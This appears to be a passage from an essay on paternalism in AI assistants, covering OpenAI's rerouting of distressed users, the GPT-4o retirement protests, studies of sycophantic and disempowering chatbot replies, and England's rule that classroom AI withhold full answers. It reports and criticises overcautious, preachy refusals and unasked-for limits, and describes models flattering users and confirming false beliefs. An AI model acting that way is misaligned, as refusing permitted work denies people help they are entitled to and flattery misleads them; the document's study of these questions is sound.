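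Later that month, users complained about GPT-4o's answers, and on 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the rerouting system. He said that ChatGPT switched models one message at a time and would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and began sending it the distressed messages that users had addressed to other fast models. The company said the updated model handled these messages as well as the reasoning model did.

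Rerouting a user in acute distress is easy to defend as soft paternalism, because her choice of model may not be fully voluntary and a bad answer could lead to her death. The aim is to keep her safe during the crisis, not to build a skill.

However, the announcement's example was acute distress, whereas Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. A widower describing his wife's funeral is discussing an emotional topic, but he may be capable of choosing which model to talk to. If he is, the soft defence does not justify switching him. He would also have to suspect a switch before he thought to ask about it.

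The evidence of benefit comes from OpenAI itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65 to 80 percent. This shows that ChatGPT came closer to OpenAI's standard, but not how the change affected users.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

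When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Thousands of users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model as an option. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) specifies that it was restored for paying subscribers.

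On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that newer models now offered better personalities and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model. Business and education customers kept it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

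### Psychological reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of *psychological reactance* in 1966. When something threatens a freedom that a person believes she has, she becomes motivated to restore it. She may get angry, argue against the reasons for the restriction, do the opposite of what someone is pressing her to do, or leave. This motivation doesn't arise if she never thought she had the freedom.

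Suppose the evening student's assistant usually writes her essays, but one night it tells her she ought to write this one herself. She might reply that the essay is pointless and the course badly designed, or take her request to another chatbot. She might even skip the reading she had planned to do, just to show that nobody can make her study. Switching chatbots or skipping the reading would leave her with less practice than if the assistant had said nothing about learning.

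How a restriction is imposed also affects how users react. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people often resisted a limit more strongly when it was openly coercive than when it arose passively. Changes that users can opt into tend to provoke less reactance than compulsory ones. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was open, compulsory and sudden, and it took away a choice paying users had already made.

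Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that heavy-handed guidance from an AI assistant can also trigger reactance and make people use it less. The claim is plausible, but they support it with Brehm's 1966 book, which is about people's reactions in general. To test it on a chatbot, researchers would need to randomly assign users different wordings of the same refusal and record what they did next. The GPT-4o protests can't replace this test, because users lost a familiar model, a choice and a style of conversation on the same day, and their reactions to each can't be separated.

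The protests also don't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which a warning should soften people's reaction. Users had no notice of the removal in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in early 2026, yet Wu found that posting was heaviest around the February retirement. People may have reacted more strongly because they had won the model back once and were now losing it for good, or the movement may have been better organised by then.

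### Lost attachment, lost choice and being judged incapable

Lai studied the first wave by collecting 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded them by hand. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had named their companion and believed it existed only in GPT-4o, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

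Others complained about losing a choice, and one insisted on a basic right "to be able to pick who I talk to". Lai then used lists of phrases to test whether this complaint went together with demands about users' rights. Such demands appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9 percent of other posts. Grief and betrayal were not significantly more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice. The strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", appeared in only 31 posts, 16 of which also included demands about rights.

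Lai interprets this as consistent with reactance. But the phrases counted as demands about rights included some about choice and consent, so the two measures partly overlap in meaning, even though no phrase counted towards both. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, whose owners were writing for an audience.

Losing a model one is attached to and losing the choice of models are separate complaints, although one person can make both. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote that the old model had been "like a friend of my heart" and asked OpenAI to let people choose it again. Restoring the model menu would have met both complaints. But users who have grown attached to a model may grieve when it is retired, even if they accept that the company had every right to retire it. Reactance theory explains the demand for a choice of models much better than it explains this grief.

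Wu followed the movement for longer, through 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to categorize them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. Rights were the only reason in about a third of the posts that mentioned them, so some people's objections didn't depend on affection for the model.

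Only 2.3 percent of the posts clear enough to code were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. That share is a poor measure of how many people left, because those who switched to another company's assistant and forgot about GPT-4o had little reason to keep posting.

A third complaint is about being judged incapable. One user in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls a child's plate away and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" The user is accusing OpenAI of paternalism in Shiffrin's sense, which is putting its judgment in place of the user's. Lai discusses the post under loss of choice, and none of Wu's seven categories of reasons is specifically about being judged incapable, so neither study shows how common this complaint was.

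It isn't clear that OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it thought users would be better off without it, since companies also withdraw products for other reasons. The complaint of paternalism fits the rerouting better, because there the system overrode the user's choice of model message by message.

Some observers discount the protests because the users were attached to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of how safely successive GPT models respond, cites earlier research as support for treating the movement as "an attachment-driven grief reaction" rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. This is probably right for some posts. But the label could become an excuse for ignoring people, and Begon gives a similar warning about the term "adaptive preferences". One of Lai's users ran a creative business with GPT-4o and lost the model without notice, which hurt her business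 regardless of how she felt about it.

### Treating adults like adults

In a post on 14 October 2025, Altman conceded that OpenAI's restrictions, meant to protect people with mental health problems, had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026). He promised to relax most of the limits. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT would soon be able to write erotica for verified adults, as part of an effort to "treat adult users like adults".

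Altman makes a familiar objection to general bans, that they burden everybody for the sake of a few. His remedy for sexual content was to sort users by age, which doesn't separate adults in crisis from adults who are fine. The restriction on erotica also has little to do with capability promotion, since OpenAI didn't impose it to build users' skills.

OpenAI hasn't kept its promise about erotica. It first planned the "adult mode" for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026). In late March it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted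 to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. As of September 2026, the mode had no launch date and the restrictions still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI did more about ChatGPT's tone. In its January announcement it promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses", and on 3 March it released GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI admits in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous model could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. The new model was meant to refuse less often, moralise less before answering and use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

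The company illustrated the change with pairs of replies. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by telling them that they weren't broken, though nothing in the question suggested they thought they were. The reply withheld nothing and took away no options, so the user had hardly any freedom to restore, but it could still annoy them by treating them as fragile. A person can therefore resent being judged incapable without experiencing reactance.

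Another pair shows that "preachy" also covers replies that aren't paternalistic. A user wanted trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery, and the older model opened with a long explanation that it couldn't help anyone hit a real target because that could make a weapon more effective. If the aim was to protect other people, the refusal may have been excessive, but it wasn't for the user's own good.

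OpenAI also struggled to find a tone that users liked. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. Between 22 January and 28 May 2026, the company revised the style of its everyday models at least five times. One revision cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encouraged people to keep chatting and worked against the break reminders.

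By late 2026, OpenAI was dividing its policies more sharply by age. On 18 August it began rolling out a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which would try to enrol young users automatically, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*. The system can override an adult age on an account if signals such as conversation topics suggest that the user is under 18, so it could mistake a teacher who talks mostly about homework for a pupil. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found the opposite error in a test described in The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. The group sent 982 prompts with signs of a teenage user from accounts registered to adults, and ChatGPT didn't switch the accounts even when prompts stated outright that the user was 13.

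The general limits on sexual content still apply to adults, and OpenAI's release notes up to May 2026 record no end to the rerouting. Some critics want more protection for adults. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version proves the company can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). The lawsuit gives OpenAI a legal reason to keep restrictions that some customers resent.

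### Whether anger shows that an intervention was wrong

The protests can't show by themselves that OpenAI wronged anyone, because reactance is a response to losing a freedom, whether or not there was a good reason for taking it away. A man whose friends take his car keys when he is drunk may be furious even if they are right to do it. The return of GPT-4o doesn't show that OpenAI wronged anyone either. Paying customers were among the protesters, so the company had a commercial reason to give in even if it thought they were mistaken.

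Users' anger matters more for some measures than for others. A user who is annoyed to see a crisis line's number can still call it, but an assistant can't build someone's judgment without her cooperation. If ChatGPT's questions irritate the woman who asked about her boyfriend, and she goes to another assistant that simply tells her to leave him, she has done none of the thinking the questions were supposed to prompt.

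If most users responded like this, OpenAI would have a good reason to stop, because a paternalistic measure is justified only if it benefits the person. Asking the questions still wouldn't be wrong. The woman might have answered them willingly if ChatGPT had also offered her an opinion.

Users' reasons deserve more weight than their anger. The creative professional's complaint about the lack of notice would have been just as good in a polite email. The charge that OpenAI thinks it knows best is strong where the company overrode a calm adult's choice of model but weak where it only stopped offering an old product, although the posts about the old product may have been angrier.

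It is just as hard to draw conclusions from acceptance. Few people will complain about a pop-up they can dismiss with one click, so the lack of widespread complaints about break reminders doesn't show that they help anyone. Users couldn't object to the rerouting until they noticed it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable, sometimes saying what sounded nice instead of what helped. The company later said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness than whether people liked an answer in the moment.

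## Users who rate highly the conversations that may weaken them

Developers use people's immediate reactions to answers to train their models. A common method is to collect people's judgments of which answer is better and train a second program, called a *preference model*, to predict those judgments. They then reward the assistant for answers the preference model scores highly. If people like answers that are bad for them, the assistant may learn to give those answers.

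Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use the term *alignment myopia* for this focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later effects. They think it threatens people's thinking, relationships, emotional health and sense of agency. Their paper is a survey, so its diagnosis depends on the studies it cites, and several of those are less conclusive than the diagnosis suggests.

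### What the Claude study measured

The largest body of evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

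A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- *Reality distortion*: the assistant confirms or invents false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that the government is plotting against the user.
- *Value judgment distortion*: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking it to tell her whether she is a good person.
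- *Action distortion*: the user hands over decisions or actions that express her values, for instance by having the assistant write all her messages to someone she is dating.

None of these is the same as losing a capability, since a user can send one message that misrepresents her and still be able to write her own. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to live by her values. Their example of a harmless loss is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

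Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for value judgment or action distortion | Between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
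| Signs that reality distortion had happened | 0.048% |
| Signs that action distortion had happened | 0.018% |
| Signs that value judgment distortion had happened | None found |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Their counts of actual distortion are probably too low, because a user who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

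Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. It counts a "moderate" rating as correct if the human chose "mild", and the researchers' analysis of user approval depends on the distinction between those two levels. The first filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

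### High ratings and regret

The researchers also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern was different when distortion seemed to have already happened. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs. Ratings were far below average when there were signs that users' value judgments or actions had actually been distorted. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the classifier counted regret as a sign of distortion, so the low ratings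 partly result from how it selected these cases.

The high ratings are also hard to interpret. Each one covers a whole conversation, so someone might click thumbs up because a letter to her landlord was well written, whatever else the assistant did. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model favors disempowering replies, as users appear to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts to elicit such replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. So training on this model's scores probably wouldn't make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

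This result depends on what counts as a disempowering reply. When a user asked for a moral judgment, the grader counted a direct answer as disempowering but accepted a refusal, a question about the user's own values, or a request for consent. By that standard, a friend who answers "yes, you were rude to her" has disempowered you. The grader sometimes rated replies with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". A preference model that scores such replies the same may be more accurate than the grader.

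### Flattery, and advice that changes little

Experiments can compare different replies given to similar people, which ratings of past conversations can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

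People whose model took their side were 25 percent more convinced they had been right and 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9 percent higher and said they were more likely to return. The effects on judgment were larger in two experiments with written scenarios, in which a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

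The study had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval rather than the flattery. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated intention to return after a single exchange. Still, the study is good evidence that people can prefer the reply that worsens their judgment.

Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". If they wanted an impartial opinion, the model didn't give them one, and an assistant that did would be doing what they asked. Similarly, if a user asks whether the government is really following him, telling him that the evidence is weak doesn't override his wishes, even if he gives the answer a thumbs down. Much of the evidence against flattery therefore supports honesty, which doesn't need a paternalistic justification.

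People may also act on advice without gaining much from it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The rate stayed above 60 percent even for severe problems. Yet their well-being was slightly worse than the control group's straight after the conversation, and no different by the follow-up.

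This isn't evidence of harm, and rates of worsening depression and anxiety were similar in all groups. It also doesn't show that the advice was useless. The control group had a friendly conversation with an AI too, so the trial can't show whether both groups did better than people who had no conversation. Someone who asks whether to take a job may also make a better decision without being measurably happier three weeks later.

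### Adapted to the product or content to delegate

The high ratings may express adaptive preferences, which have narrowed to the options a person is used to. On this view, people get used to an assistant that agrees with them and decides for them, lose patience with friends who argue, and end up wanting what the product supplies.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found some support for this in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those assigned a flattering AI felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than those given a neutral AI, although the difference was small (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and they spent no less time with others.

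Use alone can change how people see an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from a language model every day for five days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. But a person who comes to find a tool more useful over five days may simply have learned what it is good for.

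Another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments counts against the theory. They gave 500 people short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was the choice of 54.6 percent, who tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They had just tried the alternatives, and a few minutes is hardly long enough for a product to change what someone wants, so they seem to have liked agreement before the experiment began.

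Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings might reflect a "robust human desire to defer". They say that deferring isn't disempowering in itself, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. If a man has always asked his wife to write the difficult letters and now asks Claude, Claude hasn't reshaped his preferences.

Some users' preferences may also have adapted to a lack of support from other people rather than to the product. About a quarter of the users who relied on Claude most heavily seemed to have no working support from family, friends or professionals. If one of them says that only Claude understands her, she may have lowered her hopes of other people. But Sen argues that people with few options deserve more of them, and an assistant that turns her away leaves her with fewer.

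Several questions would help to tell a reasonable wish to delegate from a preference that the product has formed:

| Question | Reasonable delegation | Preference formed by the product |
|---|---|---|
| When did the wish begin? | Before she used an assistant | It grew with use, as other ways of managing came to seem too hard |
| Does it survive a fair trial of the alternatives? | She tries them and still prefers to delegate | She changes her mind once she has tried them |
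| Does it survive the facts? | She knows the assistant tends to take her side | She wants its opinion because she thinks it is impartial |
| What does she think later? | She is content with what was done in her name | She feels that it wasn't really her |
| Can she stop? | She takes tasks back when they matter to her | She is distressed or lost without it |

No single answer settles the matter. People sometimes regret choices they made freely, and a wish that grew with use may reflect good experience. The chess players who kept pressing the button for the best move knew exactly what it was doing to their game. A man who asks an assistant for a text to send his sister after an argument may hate writing, or may no longer be able to talk to her without a script, and the assistant can't tell which from his request.

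### From poor evidence to overridden wishes

It is tempting to argue from these studies as follows:

1. Users rate highly some conversations that may harm them.
2. So a high rating is poor evidence that a conversation was good for the user.
3. So an assistant may refuse what a user asks for when refusing would be better for her.

The second step is well supported, but the third doesn't follow from it. Developers can use ratings as evidence when they judge a conversation, but a user's request is a decision about her own affairs, which she has a right to make even if she is a poor judge of her welfare. Similarly, a waiter should bring a diner the steak he orders, even though the diner's enjoyment of it is poor evidence of its effect on his cholesterol.

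Beyond the first two steps, even someone who accepts hard paternalism has to show that this user would be harmed, that a refusal would leave him better off, and that nothing milder would work. None of these studies tested refusals. The disapproving model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment and the challenging model in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment each still gave its opinion.

If an assistant stopped giving direct answers in all conversations about relationships, it would also affect more than 11 unflagged conversations for every one with moderate or severe potential. Acting only on severe cases would require a very accurate classifier. Even if a classifier caught 90 percent of conversations with severe potential for reality distortion and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others, about 15 of every 16 flags would be false alarms, because severe cases make up only 0.076 percent of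 the total.

Sharma and colleagues' account of empowerment also counts against overriding people. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its value judgments for a user's risks disempowering him, however well-intentioned it is. An assistant that refuses to write to the man's sister on the grounds that he should find his own words is making a value judgment about his family. Sharma and colleagues make an exception for acute crises, where they put immediate safety first.

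### Changing the training, telling the user and asking

Developers can respond to misleading ratings without refusing anyone's requests. The most direct way is to train on a better measure. For example, they could ask users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the advice, which would leave the judgment with the users. Their answers would reveal the messages they regretted sending, but not the false beliefs they still held.

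Longer-term measures can also go wrong. Denton and colleagues describe how the companies behind recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", which they then mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. An assistant trained that way could be rewarded for making people dependent. Denton and colleagues ask developers to say whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values, rather than replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. This matters because a developer could also train an assistant to deflect every request for an opinion, and so override all its users without announcing a refusal.

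A developer can also tell users what the product tends to do. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a flattering reply came from an AI, but not that it was designed to agree with them, which would have been far more useful to know. These people trusted the reply less than people who thought a human had written it, though it swayed both groups equally.

When someone hands over a personal decision, as the man does, the simplest response is to ask whether he wants a finished text or help working out what he thinks. Sharma and colleagues also suggest occasional check-ins, which suit someone who comes back for every message better than someone who asks once. Users could also settle the question in advance by switching on a mode meant to protect their well-being. If the man says he just wants the text, the assistant can write it and mention that his sister may have a point.

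## England's rule against full answers in classroom AI

In January 2026 the Department for Education, the ministry responsible for England's schools, asked companies to make AI products for learners withhold full answers by default. It made the request by adding four sections to its safety standards for schools and colleges, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation.

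The cognitive development section of the Department for Education's *Generative AI* says products should not provide final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples "by default". A product should start with hints or partial steps, ask the learner to attempt something or explain what she understands, and show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". If a pupil asks for the solution to $3x + 5 = 20$, the product might ask her what to subtract from both sides. If she tries and gets stuck, it may eventually show her the full solution, which the guarded tutor in the Turkish experiment never did.

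The product should also record when pupils ask it to do their thinking, and report this to teachers. The department's examples of such requests include clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting an automatic completion of more than a few words.

The other new sections cover more than learning. Products should avoid names, avatars and phrases like "I think" that make them seem like people, except in short roleplay with a teaching purpose. For example, an AI could play a waiter so that a pupil can practise ordering coffee in French, but an AI maths tutor shouldn't be called Max. Products should also limit how long pupils use them and direct pupils in distress to human help. They shouldn't flatter or frighten users, make them feel guilty or try to keep them online.

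### What can be switched off, and by whom

| Rule | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No full answers by default | A genuine attempt, or a specific case such as reviewing earlier knowledge | The product judges the attempt; the department names nobody for other cases |
| A barrier between coaching and modes that give full solutions more readily | Getting past some friction, or a teacher's approval | The learner or the teacher, depending on the design |
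| Hard time limits | A reset, or an override with a recorded reason | A teacher can do either; an administrator can reset |
| No human-like presentation | Short roleplay with a teaching purpose | The department names nobody |
| No manipulation | Nothing, though small rewards such as badges are acceptable | Nobody |

The time limits are the clearest case of force. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the product should end the session and lock her out. The department doesn't specify how long the limit should be, so a supplier could set it at 20 minutes or three hours.

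The rule on answers is vaguer. "By default" suggests that somebody can change the setting, but the department doesn't explicitly give teachers a general power to do so, and it wants exceptions "only" in specific cases. A "genuine" attempt is also hard for software to recognise. It could accept a random number that a pupil types just to get the solution, or miss the effort of a pupil who thinks for ten minutes without typing anything.

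The rule is also hard to reconcile with the section on manipulation, which prohibits products from threatening "withholding of benefits if users fail to complete certain actions". Read literally, this would forbid an AI tutor from telling a pupil that she must try a step before it shows her the solution. The department presumably means pressure unrelated to teaching. But then a supplier has to decide what is good for the pupil's learning in order to distinguish forbidden pressure from required withholding.

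### Whether suppliers have to comply

The standards are guidance, and they say what products "should" do and what the department "expects". Several older sections cite laws that bind companies, such as data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, but the four new sections cite none. The document sets no penalty for a supplier whose tutor gives full answers.

Schools can still put pressure on suppliers by buying other products. The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), training material for school and college staff, advises them always to follow the standards. The government can also put pressure on suppliers through its own contracts. Products in its new tutoring programme must meet the standards, according to the department's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The programme is for pupils in Years 9 and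 10, mostly aged 13 to 15, and the department expects it could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

Ministers have been slower to legislate. The 5Rights Foundation's *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* reports that the government rejected amendments to a schools bill that would have set standards for classroom technology. But in November 2026, the Department for Education began consulting on a certification scheme that it would run. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that taking part may become a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer. The proposals cover AI tutors and platforms for pupils with special educational needs, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). If certification includes the rule on full answers and becomes compulsory, companies will have to follow that teaching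 preference to sell to schools.

### The minister's reason and the pupils' request

Bridget Phillipson, then education secretary, announced the changes in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit*. She justified the rule on answers by saying that pupils learn by making a genuine effort before they get help, so AI must "encourage, not spoon feed". She introduced this claim with "we know", which slightly overstates the evidence, since in Turkey the pupils whose tutor gave only hints did no better in the exam than those with a textbook.

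Phillipson also mentioned a consultation with more than a thousand young people, which Davies describes in *Generative AI in Education*. In November and December 2025, pupils from Year 6 to Year 13 (roughly ages 10 to 18) in 23 settings spent an hour or two learning about AI, discussing its uses and voting on statements. The organisers and the department supplied the first ten statements, and pupils added others.

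Pupils complained that AI was too quick to offer easy answers. They suggested that educational AI needed a "school mode" with adequate restrictions and a tightly defined purpose. Some wanted tools that encouraged step-by-step learning instead of answering directly, and some proposed daily limits on use. A notable minority wanted a ban or very limited use.

Davies argues in a later article, *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, that the new standards' section on cognitive development captures the pupils' idea of a special mode for schools, and that the consultation gives the standards "a powerful mandate". The mandate is much clearer for some rules than for others. Groups agreed almost unanimously that somebody should officially check AI tools before schools use them, and a clear majority opposed AI tutors discussing friendships or family problems. But Davies' summary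 lists the refusal of direct answers among several ideas for reducing risks and doesn't give the number of pupils who supported it.

In a survey described in Oxford University Press' *New research shows teenagers are divided over AI use for schoolwork*, 41 percent of teenagers wanted AI to help them reach the answer on their own, while about one in five wanted the answer straight away. So the rule probably gives more teenagers what they want than it overrides, but it does override some. Even a pupil who voted for a school mode may want the answer straight away months later. Unlike with ChatGPT's study mode, the school would control whether the mode she asked for was on.

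The department took advice from pupils, interviewed experts and reviewed research, but it made the decision itself. Davies wants students to have a stronger role in deciding whether products are ready for use, which would partly meet the democratic constraint that Davis and Wells put on development projects.

### Two arguments for making children practise

Nussbaum objects to making adults use their capabilities, but she accepts compulsory schooling because people need it to become capable adults. Few critics say that it seriously wrongs children. Two arguments support compulsory schooling, and they are easy to confuse because they usually lead to the same conclusion about how to treat children.

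The *judgment argument* is that children can't yet decide well for themselves. A seven-year-old who would rather play than learn to read doesn't really know what it is like to be an adult who can't read a tenancy agreement, so overriding her is soft paternalism.

The *practice argument* is Claassen's case for capability training, that people can gain or keep certain abilities only by using them.

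The judgment argument stops applying as a child matures, at different ages for different decisions. A 12-year-old girl may judge well which friends to spend her lunch hour with, but not whether to give up mathematics. The practice argument applies at any age. Someone who takes up algebra at 45 needs to work through problems as much as a 14-year-old does, and may forget how to do them if she stops. At most, the argument stops applying for as long as she is good enough for her purposes.

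Children are the easiest case for the capability approach because two arguments combine to support it. Pupils need practice to learn, so a tutor should hold back the answer, and they are immature, so their objections don't settle the matter. Adults also can't say that a pupil is responsible for what she fails to learn, since it would be harsh to tell a woman of 30 that she chose at nine not to learn fractions. Once she is mature, only the argument about practice remains, and withholding answers against her will on that basis is hard paternalism.

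Phillipson defended the rule on answers with the practice argument. That argument fits the text, which sets the same expectations for learners aged six and 18, although the department expects content filters to vary with age and need. But the argument also applies beyond school. The standards cover colleges, which in England also teach adults, and the cognitive development section refers simply to "learners". If the evening student's college bought a tutor built to these standards, she too would have to make a genuine attempt before it showed her a full answer.

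### A capable 17-year-old

The department knows that its rules need interpreting and has been working with Oxford University on a collection of illustrative examples. AIEOU's *Call for Submissions* asked the public to imagine products that comply with the rules, products that don't, and "edge cases" that are hard to classify.

One such case is a girl of 17 who expects a top grade in mathematics. She has solved forty integration problems this week and wants to see the tutor's solution to the next one so she can compare its method with hers. The judgment argument hardly applies, since she knows a good deal about how she learns. The practice argument is also weak, because she has already practised. Typing a first step would take her perhaps a minute. A hard time limit would be worse if it locked her out at nine in the evening before an exam, when no teacher was working who could reset it.

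The Oxford Education Deanery's *Exploring DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards with AIEOU* (2026) invited students her age to a workshop on what the standards should mean in practice. If she can help interpret the rule, she can probably also judge when she needs an answer.

Joel Anderson and Rutger Claassen discuss a more dramatic example in *Sailing Alone* (2012). At 13, the Dutch girl Laura Dekker announced that she would sail around the world alone. Child protection authorities went to court to stop her, but she left at 14 and finished at 16. Anderson and Claassen ask whether society may prevent a precocious teenager from taking a risk that it would have to let an adult take. If competence is all that matters, it is hard to justify stopping a competent teenager while leaving a less competent adult alone. They therefore look beyond the individual to the "regime of childhood", the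 laws and customs that give the young a separate status. A society may have good reasons for such a status even though some people who have it could manage without it.

This gives a school a reason to restrict the 17-year-old girl without calling her immature. Age limits are predictable, avoid the need to test each person's maturity, and let young people make mistakes without bearing all the consequences. But these advantages are smaller in a classroom than in a court, because her teacher already assesses her every week and could quickly decide that she should have full solutions. A rule that her teacher can lift for her is easier to defend than one that applies to every learner until they leave school.

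Her school can also give reasons that would apply to an adult. It has to find out what she can do without help, and she may have chosen the course. Neither reason requires the school to withhold a solution while she revises.

### A pupil who needs the worked example

Suppose a 14-year-old boy has trouble holding several steps in mind, and his teachers have agreed that he should have a complete worked example next to each new kind of problem. He reads the example, covers it up and tries a similar problem. For him the example is an *accommodation*, a change to the usual conditions that lets a disabled person take part.

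The department's rule excludes complete worked examples by default, and the section has no exception for pupils with special educational needs or disabilities. Its list of products includes tools for "personalised learning and accessibility", the kind the boy is most likely to use. He could ask for a worked example after a genuine attempt, but he needs the example to make that attempt.

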